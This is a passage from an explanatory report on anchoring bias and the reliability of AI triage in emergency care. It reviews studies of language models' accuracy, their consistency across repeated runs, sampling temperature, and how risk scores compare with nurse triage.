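Not all psychologists would call this anchoring. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* describes an anchor as a starting point that changes how people weigh later information, without much effect on what information they look for. In the original form of the idea, the anchor could even be a random number. The veterans' doctors looked for different information, ordering more tests for heart failure and fewer for clots, which resembles confirmation bias at least as much as anchoring. Unlike a random number, "heart failure" is also useful information that a doctor should give some weight, so the study has to show that doctors gave it too much.

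### Weaker evidence about nurses

The veterans' study covers what happened after triage, when doctors read what nurses had written. Few researchers have studied whether nurses themselves anchor when they choose a triage level. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Cognitive bias during clinical decision-making and its influence on patient outcomes* (2023), a review of cognitive bias in emergency care found 18 studies. Only five looked at nurses alone, and all five concerned triage. *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making* reports that in a broader review of bias in nursing, only 16 of 77 studies observed real care or examined patient charts. More than half relied on written cases, surveys or nurses' memories.

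Egoda Kapuralalage, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical decision-making*, surveyed 78 triage nurses at an Australian hospital. The nurses took tests for several biases and then triaged six written cases. Eighty-two percent showed anchoring bias, but after adjustment for age, sex, education and experience, neither anchoring nor any other bias tested was significantly associated with triage accuracy. Egoda Kapuralalage and colleagues suggest that bias may have a limited influence on well-trained nurses.

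The survey was too small to be very reassuring. If 82 percent of the nurses anchored, only about 14 did not, and those 14 made about 84 triage decisions. If nurses get about 60 percent of written cases right, as they did in the studies with an official answer key, a difference in accuracy of less than about 12 percentage points between the two groups would go undetected more often than not. The survey also compared nurses who showed anchoring on a test with nurses who didn't, while a hospital would want to know how often a misleading first impression changes the triage level a nurse gives.

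AONL's *Study: ED triage nurses exhibit cognitive biases*, a news item from an association of nurse leaders, describes a larger survey in which 208 emergency nurses at four hospitals answered questions about five scenarios. For a patient at the most urgent level, they chose the "unbiased" response only 51 percent of the time. The other 49 percent can't all count as evidence of bias, because nurses often get the most urgent written cases wrong. The Swiss nurses described earlier undertriaged 57 percent of level 1 cases in an ordinary test of the ESI. To measure an anchor's effect, researchers would need to give some nurses a case with the misleading detail and others the same case without it.

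### Six language models in the middle of an interview

Researchers can run that kind of experiment much more easily on software, because they can show a model the same conversation many times with one thing changed. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with six language models in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*. They noted that most tests of AI triage use finished records, in which a nurse has already asked the questions and written down what mattered. A nurse or AI agent in the middle of an interview would not have such a record.

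The researchers took 425 records of US emergency visits, spread almost evenly over the five ESI levels, and used software to turn each into a conversation of about 20 turns between a nurse and a patient. Two clinicians with more than 20 years of emergency experience between them also wrote 50 conversations from scratch. The models were given each conversation over five checkpoints. The first included only the opening four turns, which contain the chief complaint, and the other four added the rest of the conversation a quarter at a time. At each checkpoint, the models had to choose an ESI level, with the ESI rules included in their instructions.

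The table gives quadratic kappa against the recorded level. For the 425 cases it also gives each model's score on the finished record.

| Model | Finished record | Simulated: first four turns | Simulated: whole conversation | Clinician-written: first four turns | Clinician-written: whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
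| Gemma 4 31B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on finished records, 0.701, but scored only half as much after reading a whole simulated conversation about the same patients. No model clearly improved between the first four turns and the end, although the remaining sixteen or so turns included the vital signs and medical history. The two Qwen models got significantly worse on the simulated conversations, and all the other changes could be due to chance.

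The models mostly chose levels 2 and 3. They undertriaged level 1 patients at every stage and overtriaged many patients at levels 4 and 5. They also made similar mistakes, since they agreed with one another (an average kappa of about 0.72 on the simulated conversations) much more than with the recorded levels. A hospital therefore couldn't fix the problem by letting several models vote.

Asking the models to reason at length before answering didn't fix the problem either, nor did giving them a step-by-step plan or taking the majority of five answers. With its reasoning mode on, GPT-5.5 scored 0.69 on the opening of the clinician-written conversations, its best result, but only 0.41 after reading them in full.

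In another test, the models could either choose a triage level at a checkpoint or wait for more of the conversation. Three clinicians did the same with 50 of the simulated conversations. They scored 0.887, 0.929 and 0.943, while the best model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.295 and the two smallest models scored almost zero. The clinicians tended to wait longer before deciding. However, the models did no better when they had to read to the end, so deciding too early can't be their main problem.

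### What the models did with later evidence

Srirag and colleagues deleted or moved some turns of the conversation to find out which ones mattered. Removing the first four turns lowered kappa at the first checkpoint by 0.03 to 0.21. When they kept those turns but deleted the rest up to the midpoint, kappa at the end changed by about 0.01 at most. They concluded that the chief complaint determines the model's decision and that later turns have little influence.

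The second half of this conclusion is well supported, but the first half is less so. By the end of the conversation, deleting the opening had lowered kappa by only 0.01 to 0.09, and for three of the six models the drop could be due to chance. If the opening fixed the triage level, removing it should have lowered kappa more. The models could probably work out the complaint from the rest of the conversation. When the researchers hid the opening and asked each model for the chief complaint, the answers were fairly close in meaning to the original.

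The order of the turns mattered even less by the end of the conversation. In one version the researchers moved the opening to the end, so the models eventually read the same words in a different order. Final kappa changed by between −0.03 and +0.01, and all of these changes could be due to chance. Shuffling the turns also made no clear difference to the final score. Anchoring means giving extra weight to whatever came first, so moving the complaint from first to last should have reduced its influence. These models seem instead to pick a level from the general subject of the complaint, wherever it appears, and to make little use of the details. However, kappa can stay the same while many individual patients change levels in both directions, so counting the changed levels would be a better test of order.

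The result for Mrs. Doyle could be the same whichever explanation is right. A model might assign her level 3 when she reports burning on urination, and keep her there when she mentions the shaking chill ten turns later.

Srirag and colleagues also looked at how much probability the four open models gave to the recorded level. They measured this as surprisal:

surprisal = −ln(probability the model gave to the recorded level)

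Surprisal is 0 when a model gives the recorded level a probability of 1, and 1.61 when it gives all five levels equal probability. On the simulated conversations, average surprisal rose for all four models as they read more. It rose from 2.51 to 3.71 for the larger Qwen model and from 8.45 to 10.27 for the larger Gemma model. The researchers interpret this as the models moving away from the right answer as they received more evidence.

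The rise in surprisal could also come from the models simply becoming more confident. All four did worse by this measure than if they had given every triage level equal probability, which means they were often confidently wrong, and more confidence in wrong answers raises surprisal. For example, a model that is right about half its patients, giving the recorded level a probability of 0.90, and wrong about the others, giving it 0.05, has an average surprisal of about 1.55. If it keeps the same answers but these probabilities become 0.99 and 0.005, its average surprisal rises to about 2.65. The larger Gemma model fits this pattern, because its kappa barely moved while its surprisal rose. On the clinician-written conversations, surprisal also rose for three of the four models but fell for the smaller Gemma model.

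A triage agent that became more confident during an interview without becoming more accurate would still have a serious fault. A nurse would naturally trust the agent more if it showed 99 percent confidence after a long interview than after only four turns, even though it was just as likely to be right at both points.

### Did the simulated conversations lose information?

A much simpler explanation for the poor scores is that the software that wrote the conversations left out or blurred facts from the records. In that case, no reader could have worked out the right triage level, and the scores wouldn't show a weakness in the models.

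The three clinicians' scores are the best evidence against this, because a person could evidently find the information, at least in those 50 conversations. A nurse with one year of emergency experience scored a kappa of 0.943. With patients spread evenly over five levels, that means the nurse matched the recorded level for at least about three quarters of them. The other two clinicians were doctors, one with two years in emergency care and one with three months. All three became co-authors of the paper, but they didn't see the recorded levels or the models' answers.

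The clinicians did surprisingly well. In a three-country study, nurses trained in the ESI matched only 59 percent of the official answers, and the clinicians here were trying to match a level that another nurse had once given a real patient. The researchers knew that level when they generated each conversation, so the software may have made the simulated patient sound typical of it. If so, the clinicians' scores are a poor guide to real triage, and the models' failure is harder to excuse because they had the same clues.

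Other results suggest that the simulated conversations are part of the problem. At the end of the conversation, the models scored between 0.33 and 0.46 on simulated conversations and between 0.48 and 0.63 on clinician-written ones, which is not far below their scores on finished records. Red flags also separated level 1 from level 5 cases less clearly in the simulated conversations. Claude and GPT both picked out an average of 3.8 red flags in level 1 cases and 1.8 in level 5 cases, compared with 5.0 and 0.8 in the clinician-written conversations. But the two sets describe different patients, and clinicians who invent a case may make it unusually clear. Nobody tested the models on finished records of the 50 invented cases, so the true size of the gap between conversations and records is unknown.

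The instructions may also have contributed to the errors. The models were told to follow the rules exactly and to move a level 3 patient up to level 2 if any vital sign was in the danger zone, whereas under the ESI handbook the nurse only has to consider doing so. The stricter rule would move some patients up a level as their readings came in, which might help explain why more information didn't raise the scores. But the models had the same rule when they read the finished records, so it can't explain why they did so much better on those.

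A fairly cheap experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could have a clinician write an ordinary triage note from each simulated conversation alone, then give the notes to the models. If the models' scores rose to about 0.7, the facts must have been in the conversations and the models failed to use them. If the scores stayed low, the conversations probably lacked the facts.

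Until someone does this, the 0.295 is better treated as a warning about a particular kind of test than as an estimate of how a triage agent would perform in a hospital. The models also had to read someone else's interview and could not ask their own questions. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released more capable models, which may be better at using later evidence. But a hospital can't assume this from a high score on finished records, because Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest of those scores too.

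### When relatives play down the symptoms

An anchor can also come from the people around the patient. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reassuring remarks from family or friends changed the advice of ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool launched by OpenAI in January 2026 that people can consult before they go to hospital. Mount Sinai, the hospital group where most of the researchers work, said in a statement, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), that OpenAI had reported about 40 million daily users within weeks of the tool's release.

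The researchers wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added test results and vital signs. They ran each of these 60 cases 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, whether the prompt mentioned an obstacle to getting care, and whether it included an anchoring remark. In each of the 960 runs, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters, which stood for staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department now. Three doctors had agreed on a single right answer for half the cases and on two acceptable neighbouring answers for the other half, the "edge cases".

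In the edge cases, the advice shifted in 8 of 240 answers without an anchoring remark (3.3 percent) and in 32 of 240 with one (13.3 percent), a difference of about 10 in every 100 answers. The published odds ratio of 11.7 (interval 3.7 to 36.6) makes the effect sound larger than it is. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 4.5. The published figure is higher because it compares versions of the same case, and some cases probably shifted much more easily than others.

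It isn't clear that the changes made the advice less safe. Of the 40 shifts, 21 were toward less urgent care and 19 toward more urgent care. Thirty of the 32 shifts after an anchoring remark stayed within the range the doctors had accepted. One of the journal's reviewers described the remarks as "false reassurance/alarm", and if some of them were alarming, the shifts toward more urgent care would make sense. But the published abstract mentions only relatives and friends who minimized symptoms. If the remarks only minimized symptoms, they seem to have destabilized the advice more than they reduced its urgency.

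The remarks had no significant effect in the cases with one right answer. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports undertriage in 20 of 112 answers to urgent and emergency cases without the remark and 15 of 112 with it. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that ambiguous cases leave more room for outside influence. This is plausible and matches what psychologists find in people.

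### Reassuring details inside the case

ChatGPT Health made its most serious errors for another reason. In 33 of 64 answers about emergencies (52 percent), it told patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. All 64 answers came from two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors.

Judging by its explanations, ChatGPT Health seems to have given reassuring details more weight than worrying ones. For the asthma patient, it wrote that carbon dioxide was building up in the blood, an early sign of failing breathing. It then wrote that the patient was "still speaking in full sentences" and advised waiting. For ketoacidosis, it made no errors in 16 answers when given only the symptoms, but undertriaged 5 of 16 when also given the test results. Some of its explanations cited the normal potassium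 and kidney results as reassuring, even though the other results showed ketoacidosis. The explanations may not reveal what produced the answers, but the pattern of answers is consistent with them.

Test results helped in most other cases, raising overall accuracy from 54.6 to 77.9 percent. They mainly stopped ChatGPT Health from telling people with minor problems to see a doctor. Its advice was still too urgent in 65 percent of answers to nonurgent cases, though it never told those patients to go to the emergency department. Like the six models in the interview study, it did worst at the two ends of the urgency scale. Race, sex and obstacles to care had no significant effects, but the study was too small to rule out important ones.

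In one scenario, a patient with suicidal thoughts had considered taking pills. A banner with a crisis line number appeared in all 16 answers when the prompt left out laboratory results, but in none of the 16 when it included normal ones. The researchers then tested more scenarios and found no simple rule. The banner appeared for only 4 of 14 cases, and in two of the other scenarios it appeared more often when the prompt included test results.

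### What the reviewers, OpenAI and a retest add

In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer pointed out that the headline figure of 52 percent came from only two conditions and that most of the 16 variations barely changed the answers, so the system had not really faced 960 separate tests. Ramaswamy and colleagues had added stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta after an earlier comment about the small number of emergencies. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 of those answers. Reviewers also doubted that real users would write such orderly prompts or ask for a single-letter answer. The researchers acknowledged both limits and confirmed that they had used one prompt template without testing other wordings.

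An OpenAI spokesperson raised a similar objection, telling Medical Economics that people normally use ChatGPT Health in conversations of several turns, where they can answer follow-up questions and add context. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI also argued that such questions can change the assessment of risk, and said it is still improving the product. Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that the company has also said ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". This disclaimer doesn't answer the criticism, because OpenAI also presents the service as a way to learn how urgently to seek care.

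The argument about conversations is stronger, but it assumes that a model will use the answers. In the interview study, six other models were no more accurate after about 16 more turns of questions and answers. ChatGPT Health could do better, especially if it chooses its own questions, but OpenAI would have to show this with a test.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) reran the 60 published cases on six newer models, without the anchoring remarks or other variations. They could not test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in their region. On the same four emergency cases, the models undertriaged 17 percent of the time with the original prompt. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words, the models undertriaged 50 percent of the time when answering in ordinary prose and 21 percent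 when answering with a single letter.

All the undertriaged prose answers counted as "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours", but many told the patient to be seen that day and to go to the emergency department if certain signs appeared. The doctor who checked a sample of the answers also doubted that the asthma patient needed the emergency department. The 52 percent is therefore a weak estimate of how often ChatGPT Health would fail in real emergencies, and could be too high or too low for the people who use it.

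In a smaller test, Fraile Navarro and colleagues did include the anchoring remarks. They gave two models all 16 original symptom-only versions of the asthma and ketoacidosis cases. This table shows how often each model sent the patient to the emergency department.

| Model and case | Without anchoring remark | With anchoring remark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, asthma | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2, ketoacidosis | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
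| Claude Opus 4.6, asthma | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ketoacidosis | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

Each cell has only eight answers, but chance would very rarely produce a drop from eight to one. The effect on Claude Opus 4.6 was much larger than anything Ramaswamy and colleagues found, and it occurred in cases that their doctors had classed as clear emergencies. GPT-5.2 gave the same advice every time. Models therefore seem to differ greatly in how much a relative's reassurance sways them, and a result for one model is weak evidence about another. A hospital considering an interviewing agent could run this test in an afternoon by adding "my husband thinks it's nothing" to cases whose triage level it already knows.

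## Does an AI agent give the same patient the same level every time?

Two nurses can give Mrs. Doyle different triage levels, and the same nurse can rate her case differently a few weeks later. Using the same ordinary risk score at every triage desk removes both problems, because the same data always produce the same number. A large language model, however, can give two different levels when it reads the same note twice with the same instructions, which is a failure of repeatability. It can also change its answer when someone rewords the instructions, which is a failure of reproducibility.

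### A test borrowed from factories

Manufacturers check a measuring instrument by having several workers measure the same parts several times each. The design is crossed, meaning that every worker measures every part. If one worker's readings of one part differ, the instrument is imprecise. If the workers' averages differ, they are using it differently. To test triage software this way, researchers replace the parts with patients' cases and the workers with prompts, the written instructions given to the model. They then split up the variance of all the levels:

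total variance = variance between patients + variance between prompts + variance between repeats

An ideal triage tool would have only the first of these.

Franc, Cheng and colleagues (2024) applied this design to the Canadian scale in *Repeatability, reproducibility, and diagnostic accuracy of a commercial large language model (ChatGPT)*. Five emergency physicians wrote six prompts, and a script ran each prompt 30 times on each of 61 written cases, producing 10,980 triages. Repeating the same prompt on the same case accounted for 21.0 percent of the variation, and the choice of prompt accounted for 4.0 percent. ChatGPT gave the right level 47.5 percent of the time.

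Suppose the levels have a total variance of 1, which is plausible for a five-level scale with most patients in the middle. Differences between runs on the same patient would account for 21 percent of that variance if every patient received one level on 70 percent of runs and the next level on the other 30 percent. Two runs on the same patient would then disagree 42 percent of the time.

Like kappa, these shares depend on the mix of patients. If nearly every patient in the test were a level 3, the variance between patients would be smaller, so the same amount of variation in repeated ratings of each patient would make up a larger share of the total variance.

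The small share for prompts is also misleading. In *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage*, Franc (2024) ran nine prompts ten times each on 391 simulated disaster casualties, using GPT-4 and a simpler four-colour scale. Prompts accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation, but accuracy ranged from 46.7 percent with the worst prompt to 72.0 percent with the best. Variance squares differences, so modest shifts add very little to it. For example, two prompts whose average levels are 0.4 apart add a variance of only 0.04. A hospital should therefore check the accuracy of each prompt as well as the variance share.

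The disaster study also shows that consistency is a poor guide to accuracy. The most consistent of the nine prompts was right only 54.4 percent of the time, the second-worst result. Overall, GPT-4 gave the same colour on all ten repeats for 49.3 percent of the combinations of prompt and casualty. Only 27 of the 391 casualties received the same colour from every prompt on every repeat.

Franc cites industrial guidelines that accept an instrument for general use if repeats and operators together contribute less than 10 percent of the variation, reject it above 30 percent, and allow low-risk uses in between. Manufacturers usually apply these limits to standard deviations. ChatGPT's 25 percent on the Canadian scale is a share of the variance, which corresponds to half of the standard deviation, so it clearly fails when the limits are applied that way. If they were applied to variance instead,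 ChatGPT would fall in the range allowed for low-risk uses.

### Newer models are steadier

Both of those studies tested models from 2023. Newer ones repeat themselves more often, although the studies use different measures and cases:

- Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, retested Gemini 3 Flash on written emergency cases, and only 0.4 percent of its levels changed.
- *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared two rounds of answers to questions about breathing problems. Weighted kappa between the two rounds' triage levels was 0.86 for ChatGPT-5.5, 0.77 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.69 for Grok 4.1. Out of 150 pairs of answers for each model, 2, 5 and 8 had a major inconsistency in triage.
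- Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, ran 40 cases 20 times each through a triage tool built on GPT-5.2. On average, 85 percent of the runs gave a case its most common ESI level.

The newer chatbots are roughly as consistent as the emergency staff who triaged scripted patients twice (0.757), and some may be more consistent.

GPT-5.2's 85 percent is lower than Gemini 3 Flash's result, but the two models did different tasks. Gemini read a fixed text, while GPT-5.2, in the test by Heerschap and colleagues, also interviewed a simulated patient, so the questions and answers could change from run to run. If one interview brings up Mrs. Doyle's chills and another doesn't, the levels may differ even if the model always assigns the same level to the same facts. To measure how consistent an interviewing agent is, a hospital has to repeat the whole interview.

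Patients also describe the same problem in different ways. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared models' answers to original and reworded cases, using only cases where most clinicians gave the same verdict on both versions. On one task, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 96.0 to 86.6 percent when the case was reworded in an uncertain tone. So an agent might give Mrs. Doyle different advice if she says "I think I may have had a chill" instead of "I had a shaking chill", though a clinician would respond to both the same way.

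### Temperature, and why a fixed answer can be wrong

Most of the variation between repeats is deliberate. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting known as temperature controls how random the pick is:

new probability is proportional to (original probability)^(1 / temperature)

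Suppose Mrs. Doyle does mention her chills, so she should be a level 2, but a model gives level 3 a probability of 60 percent and level 2 only 40 percent.

| Temperature | Level 3 (wrong) | Level 2 (right) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable answer, which removes the random variation. Mrs. Doyle, who had a 40 percent chance of getting the right level, would now always get a wrong one. The same setting removes a 40 percent chance of error for another patient, whose right level is the more probable one. Running the model many times and taking the most common answer has the same effect but takes more computation.

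Temperature matters even more when an agent takes several steps. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) had two small open models run each task in a simulated hospital record system five times with identical inputs. At a temperature of 0.05, the larger model placed different orders from run to run in 11 of the 21 tasks where it ordered anything. At 0.7 it did so in all 43 such tasks, and in 28 of them the runs differed in the value, dose or test recorded. In 22 of the 43, the benchmark gave every run the same failing grade, so the differences didn't show in the score. A triage agent that also orders blood tests could give Mrs. Doyle the same level each time but order different tests.

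Hospitals often can't set the temperature to 0. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, Suzuki (2026) sent the same 70 requests five times a day on two days to seven commercial models, each through two services. The models judged whether documents about medical devices met regulatory requirements, a task that, like triage, ends in a label. Eight of the fourteen services rejected a temperature of 0, and the four Google services accepted the setting but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it. Labels changed at least once in twelve of the fourteen services. GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, changed its label within a day on 14 or 18 of the 70 requests, depending on the service. Reducing the reasoning before the answer made labels less stable in seven of the eight services that allowed it.

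Even temperature 0 doesn't guarantee a fixed answer. A computer rounds numbers as it adds them, so the order of additions can slightly change the result, and that order can depend on which other users' requests the machine is processing at the same time. When two answers are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model gives. Suzuki tested this on an open model that ran on one machine. With software that prevents other requests from affecting the calculation, all 350 outputs were identical to those from requests sent one at a time. Without it, the full text varied for 58 of the 70 requests and the label for 5. The software made the run take 18 percent longer. A hospital that runs its own model can therefore get exact repeatability with a modest slowdown, but a hospital that rents one depends on its supplier for this.

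### How many errors are random?

If a model's errors were mostly random, asking it the same question several times would fix many of them. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, ran a test that separates random errors from fixed ones. They gave GPT-5.2 notes on 50 invented callers to a telephone triage service and had it choose one of five urgency levels, ten times per caller. They repeated this with a web search, with the relevant nursing guideline, and with their own system. Their system makes the model answer the guideline's questions one at a time, then applies a fixed rule to the answers.

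| Method | Right on all ten runs | Same wrong answer on all ten | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 28 | 12 | 10 |
| With web search | 28 | 9 | 13 |
| With guideline text | 43 | 1 | 6 |
| Guideline questions and fixed rule | 47 | 0 | 3 |

GPT-5.2 alone was wrong about 17 callers in an average run, so the 12 fixed errors made up about 70 percent of its mistakes. Most of its errors sent people to more urgent care than they needed.

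A hospital could use inconsistency as a partial warning sign. If it ran the model ten times per patient and sent everyone whose answer changed to a nurse, the nurse would see 10 of the 50 callers. The model was right about those callers only half the time, so the check would find doubtful cases. But 12 of the other 40 callers would get the same wrong answer every time.

Adding the guideline improved both consistency and accuracy, which suggests that a good rule can help more than lowering the temperature. But the test favoured this approach, because the guideline's publisher had written each case to test one of the guideline's questions. On two sets of cases from other sources, the full system was right only 41 and 58 percent of the time, and clinical experts judged that those cases lacked the detail the guidelines require.

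Heerschap and colleagues found the opposite combination in their second tool, which set the ESI level with a statistical model that used answers to a fixed series of yes-or-no questions. It gave every case the same level on all 20 runs, but on 10,030 hospital records it matched the nurse's level only 42.8 percent of the time, compared with 57.5 percent for GPT-5.2. It also undertriaged 29.8 percent of patients, compared with 13.1 percent for GPT-5.2. The researchers had fitted the model to those same records, which should have made it perform better on them than on new ones. One likely cause of its poor results is that it treated any symptom missing from the record as absent. If nobody had written down Mrs. Doyle's chills, a tool like that would give her the same wrong level every time.

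### Choosing between two patients at a time

A nurse with a full waiting room mostly needs to know whom to send in next. Software could build a queue by comparing patients in pairs and combining the results. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such comparisons are consistent with one another.

They can fail to do so even within a single run. Suppose a model puts Mrs. Doyle ahead of a man with a broken wrist, the man ahead of a feverish student, and the student ahead of Mrs. Doyle. No queue satisfies all three choices. This is a circular triad, and the coefficient of consistency measures how common such triads are:

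coefficient = 1 − (circular triads found) / (largest possible number)

In a large group of patients, at most about a quarter of all sets of three can be circular, and tossing a coin for every pair would produce about the same share. A coefficient of 0 therefore means that the choices are no more orderly than coin tosses, and 1 means that they contain no contradictions.

The researchers had three small open models compare 500 emergency patients from a Boston hospital in pairs. Each run covered a random 40 percent of the pairs to limit the cost. The consistency coefficients were 0.90 for Llama, 0.84 for DeepSeek and 0.82 for Qwen, which means that between 2.5 and 4.5 percent of the sets of three patients were circular, with A ranked above B, B above C, and C above A. When the researchers repeated the process, about 5 percent of pairs swapped places between the two queues for each model. Some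 of those swaps happened only because the second run had covered different pairs, so the models' own inconsistency accounts for swaps in less than 5 percent of pairs.

For the emergency patients, the models' scores for agreement between queues ran only from 0.895 to 0.897, too narrow a range to show convincingly that any model was steadier than the others. Pokharel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the two kinds of consistency are independent, and that Qwen is best on one and worst on the other. They also infer that the contradictions aren't concentrated among patients of similar urgency, because the share of circular triads stayed the same in larger groups. But they formed the smaller groups by picking patients at random from the full set, and a random subset will have about the same share of circular triads whatever causes them.

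Queues became more stable when the model made more comparisons per patient, which is a more useful result for a real waiting room. Thirty patients form only 435 pairs, so the software could compare them all. It would still need a rule for breaking circles, and a patient's place could depend on that rule. Software that sorted patients alphabetically would score perfectly on both measures, so neither shows whether the order is right.

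### Scattered errors and repeated errors

Suppose 100 patients a year come to a hospital with an infection and a pulse that looks normal only because of a beta blocker, and that three nurses in ten would undertriage such a patient. The nurses will undertriage about 30 of these patients in an average year, and between 21 and 39 in most years. If one program triages everyone instead, it may undertriage none of the 100 if it handles this combination correctly, or all of them if it doesn't. The program and the nurses could still have the same overall error rate across many kinds of patients.

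A nurse's mistake is more likely to be corrected later than a program's, however. After Mrs. Doyle has waited an hour, a second nurse may reassess her and ask about chills. A program that reassesses her from the same information will probably repeat its mistake. If hundreds of hospitals use the same program, each may see only one or two patients a year with a rarer combination of symptoms, so none of them will notice a pattern.

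Repeated errors also have an advantage, because a tester can find one with a single well-chosen case. The supplier can then correct it everywhere the agent is used, whereas a hospital has to train each nurse and, later, each replacement.

Nurses make some of the same errors because they learn from the same handbooks and colleagues. In the Swiss study, 68 of 69 nurses gave the same patient a level other than the official one. Nurses and software differ in how much their errors vary, and the size of that difference depends on the kind of patient.

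Using several models may not restore the variety. The six models that Srirag and colleagues tested, which came from four companies, agreed with one another much more than with the recorded level. Random sampling doesn't explain this, because the researchers had set the models to pick the most probable answer. On the clinician-written conversations, a majority vote of the six became less accurate as the conversation went on. Some of the agreement on the simulated conversations may come from flaws in the text that would mislead any reader. Still, a hospital that buys a second model from another company may not get an independent second opinion.

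### When the supplier changes the model

A supplier can replace an AI model much faster than a nurse's habits change. GPT-4o became unavailable while Heerschap and colleagues were still running their study, so they had to use GPT-5.2 for the remaining tests. Janiszewski and colleagues wanted to compare their system with two earlier triage methods but found that the models used in both had been retired. A hospital may also find that it can no longer buy the model tested in a published evaluation.

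A newer model can also be worse at a particular job. In *Patient Triage and Guidance in Emergency Departments Using Large Language Models*, GPT-4o was at first more consistent than the older GPT-4-Turbo. After the researchers improved the prompt, GPT-4-Turbo made no errors in ten runs, while GPT-4o made at least one error in three of its runs. The difference may be small, since each run had well over a thousand queries and a single mistake was enough to prevent a perfect score. But it shows that a hospital can't reuse a carefully tuned prompt with a new model without testing it again.

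A model's labels can change without any announcement. In Suzuki's tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label on all five runs of every request within each day. On the second day, one label had changed through one of Google's services and two through the other, although the model's name was the same. A one-day test would have missed these changes. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its label on 4 of 70 requests through Anthropic's service and on none through Amazon's. That difference could be chance, but the passages it cited as evidence changed on 11 requests through one service and 1 through the other, which is much harder to explain by chance. A hospital's records should therefore include the service and the date as well as the model's name.

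Random variation makes such changes harder to detect. If a model changes its answer on a fifth of cases anyway, one different answer after an update is weak evidence that the update changed anything. The hospital has to run the same cases many times before and after the update and compare how often each level comes up. Suzuki calculates that even when no label changes in 70 requests, the true rate of change could still be as high as 4.2 percent, or up to about eight patients a day in a department that triages 200.

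## How accurate is AI triage on real patients?

An agent that gives the same answer every time can still be wrong, so a hospital also needs to know how accurate it is on real patients. In the few studies that compared them, risk scores ranked patients by danger better than conventional triage did. General-purpose language models agree only moderately with the staff who triaged the same patients, and most tend to overtriage. But researchers have usually judged language models against the level a nurse or doctor chose at the time, which limits what we can conclude about the models' accuracy.

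### How well risk scores rank patients

*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage. Four of them tested AI models on adults in emergency departments and checked which patients later deteriorated or needed critical care. The pooled AUC across these four studies was 0.874.

AUC (area under the curve) is the same measure as the C statistic that Nguyen used for the ESI. Given two patients, only one of whom became critically ill, a model with an AUC of 0.874 gives that patient the higher risk about seven times in eight, compared with half the time by chance.

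The 95 percent interval for this average runs from 0.845 to 0.898. The prediction interval matters more to a hospital because it estimates where the AUC would fall in a new setting. It runs from 0.803 to 0.922. The lower end is slightly worse than the 0.818 that Nguyen found for ordinary ESI levels in adults under 65, with a similar outcome, so a hospital could install a risk score and gain nothing. Four studies are very few for estimating how much results vary.

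Comparisons within one study are fairer because both methods are tested on the same patients. In the four studies that reported them, the AI model's AUC was higher by 0.065 to 0.120. Some of that advantage may come from the model's finer scale. A nurse who uses five levels leaves many patients tied, and AUC counts each tied pair as half correct, while a risk score produces almost no ties.

Ties can lower nurses' AUC considerably. If nurses only divided patients into urgent and not urgent, with the sensitivity of 81.5 percent and specificity of 81.7 percent that Wandl and colleagues found for the ESI, their AUC would be 0.816. A risk score with the same sensitivity and specificity at that cutoff, but which also ranks the patients on each side of it, could have an AUC of about 0.90 (if the scores of truly urgent and non-urgent patients follow bell curves of equal width). The ESI's five levels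 leave fewer ties than two would, so the real disadvantage is smaller. A finer ranking still helps in deciding whom to call next, but it doesn't mean that the score identifies more of the critically ill.

### Why the AUC doesn't settle the cut-off

A hospital has to pick a cut-off to turn a risk score into a triage decision, and two scores with the same AUC can perform very differently at that cut-off.

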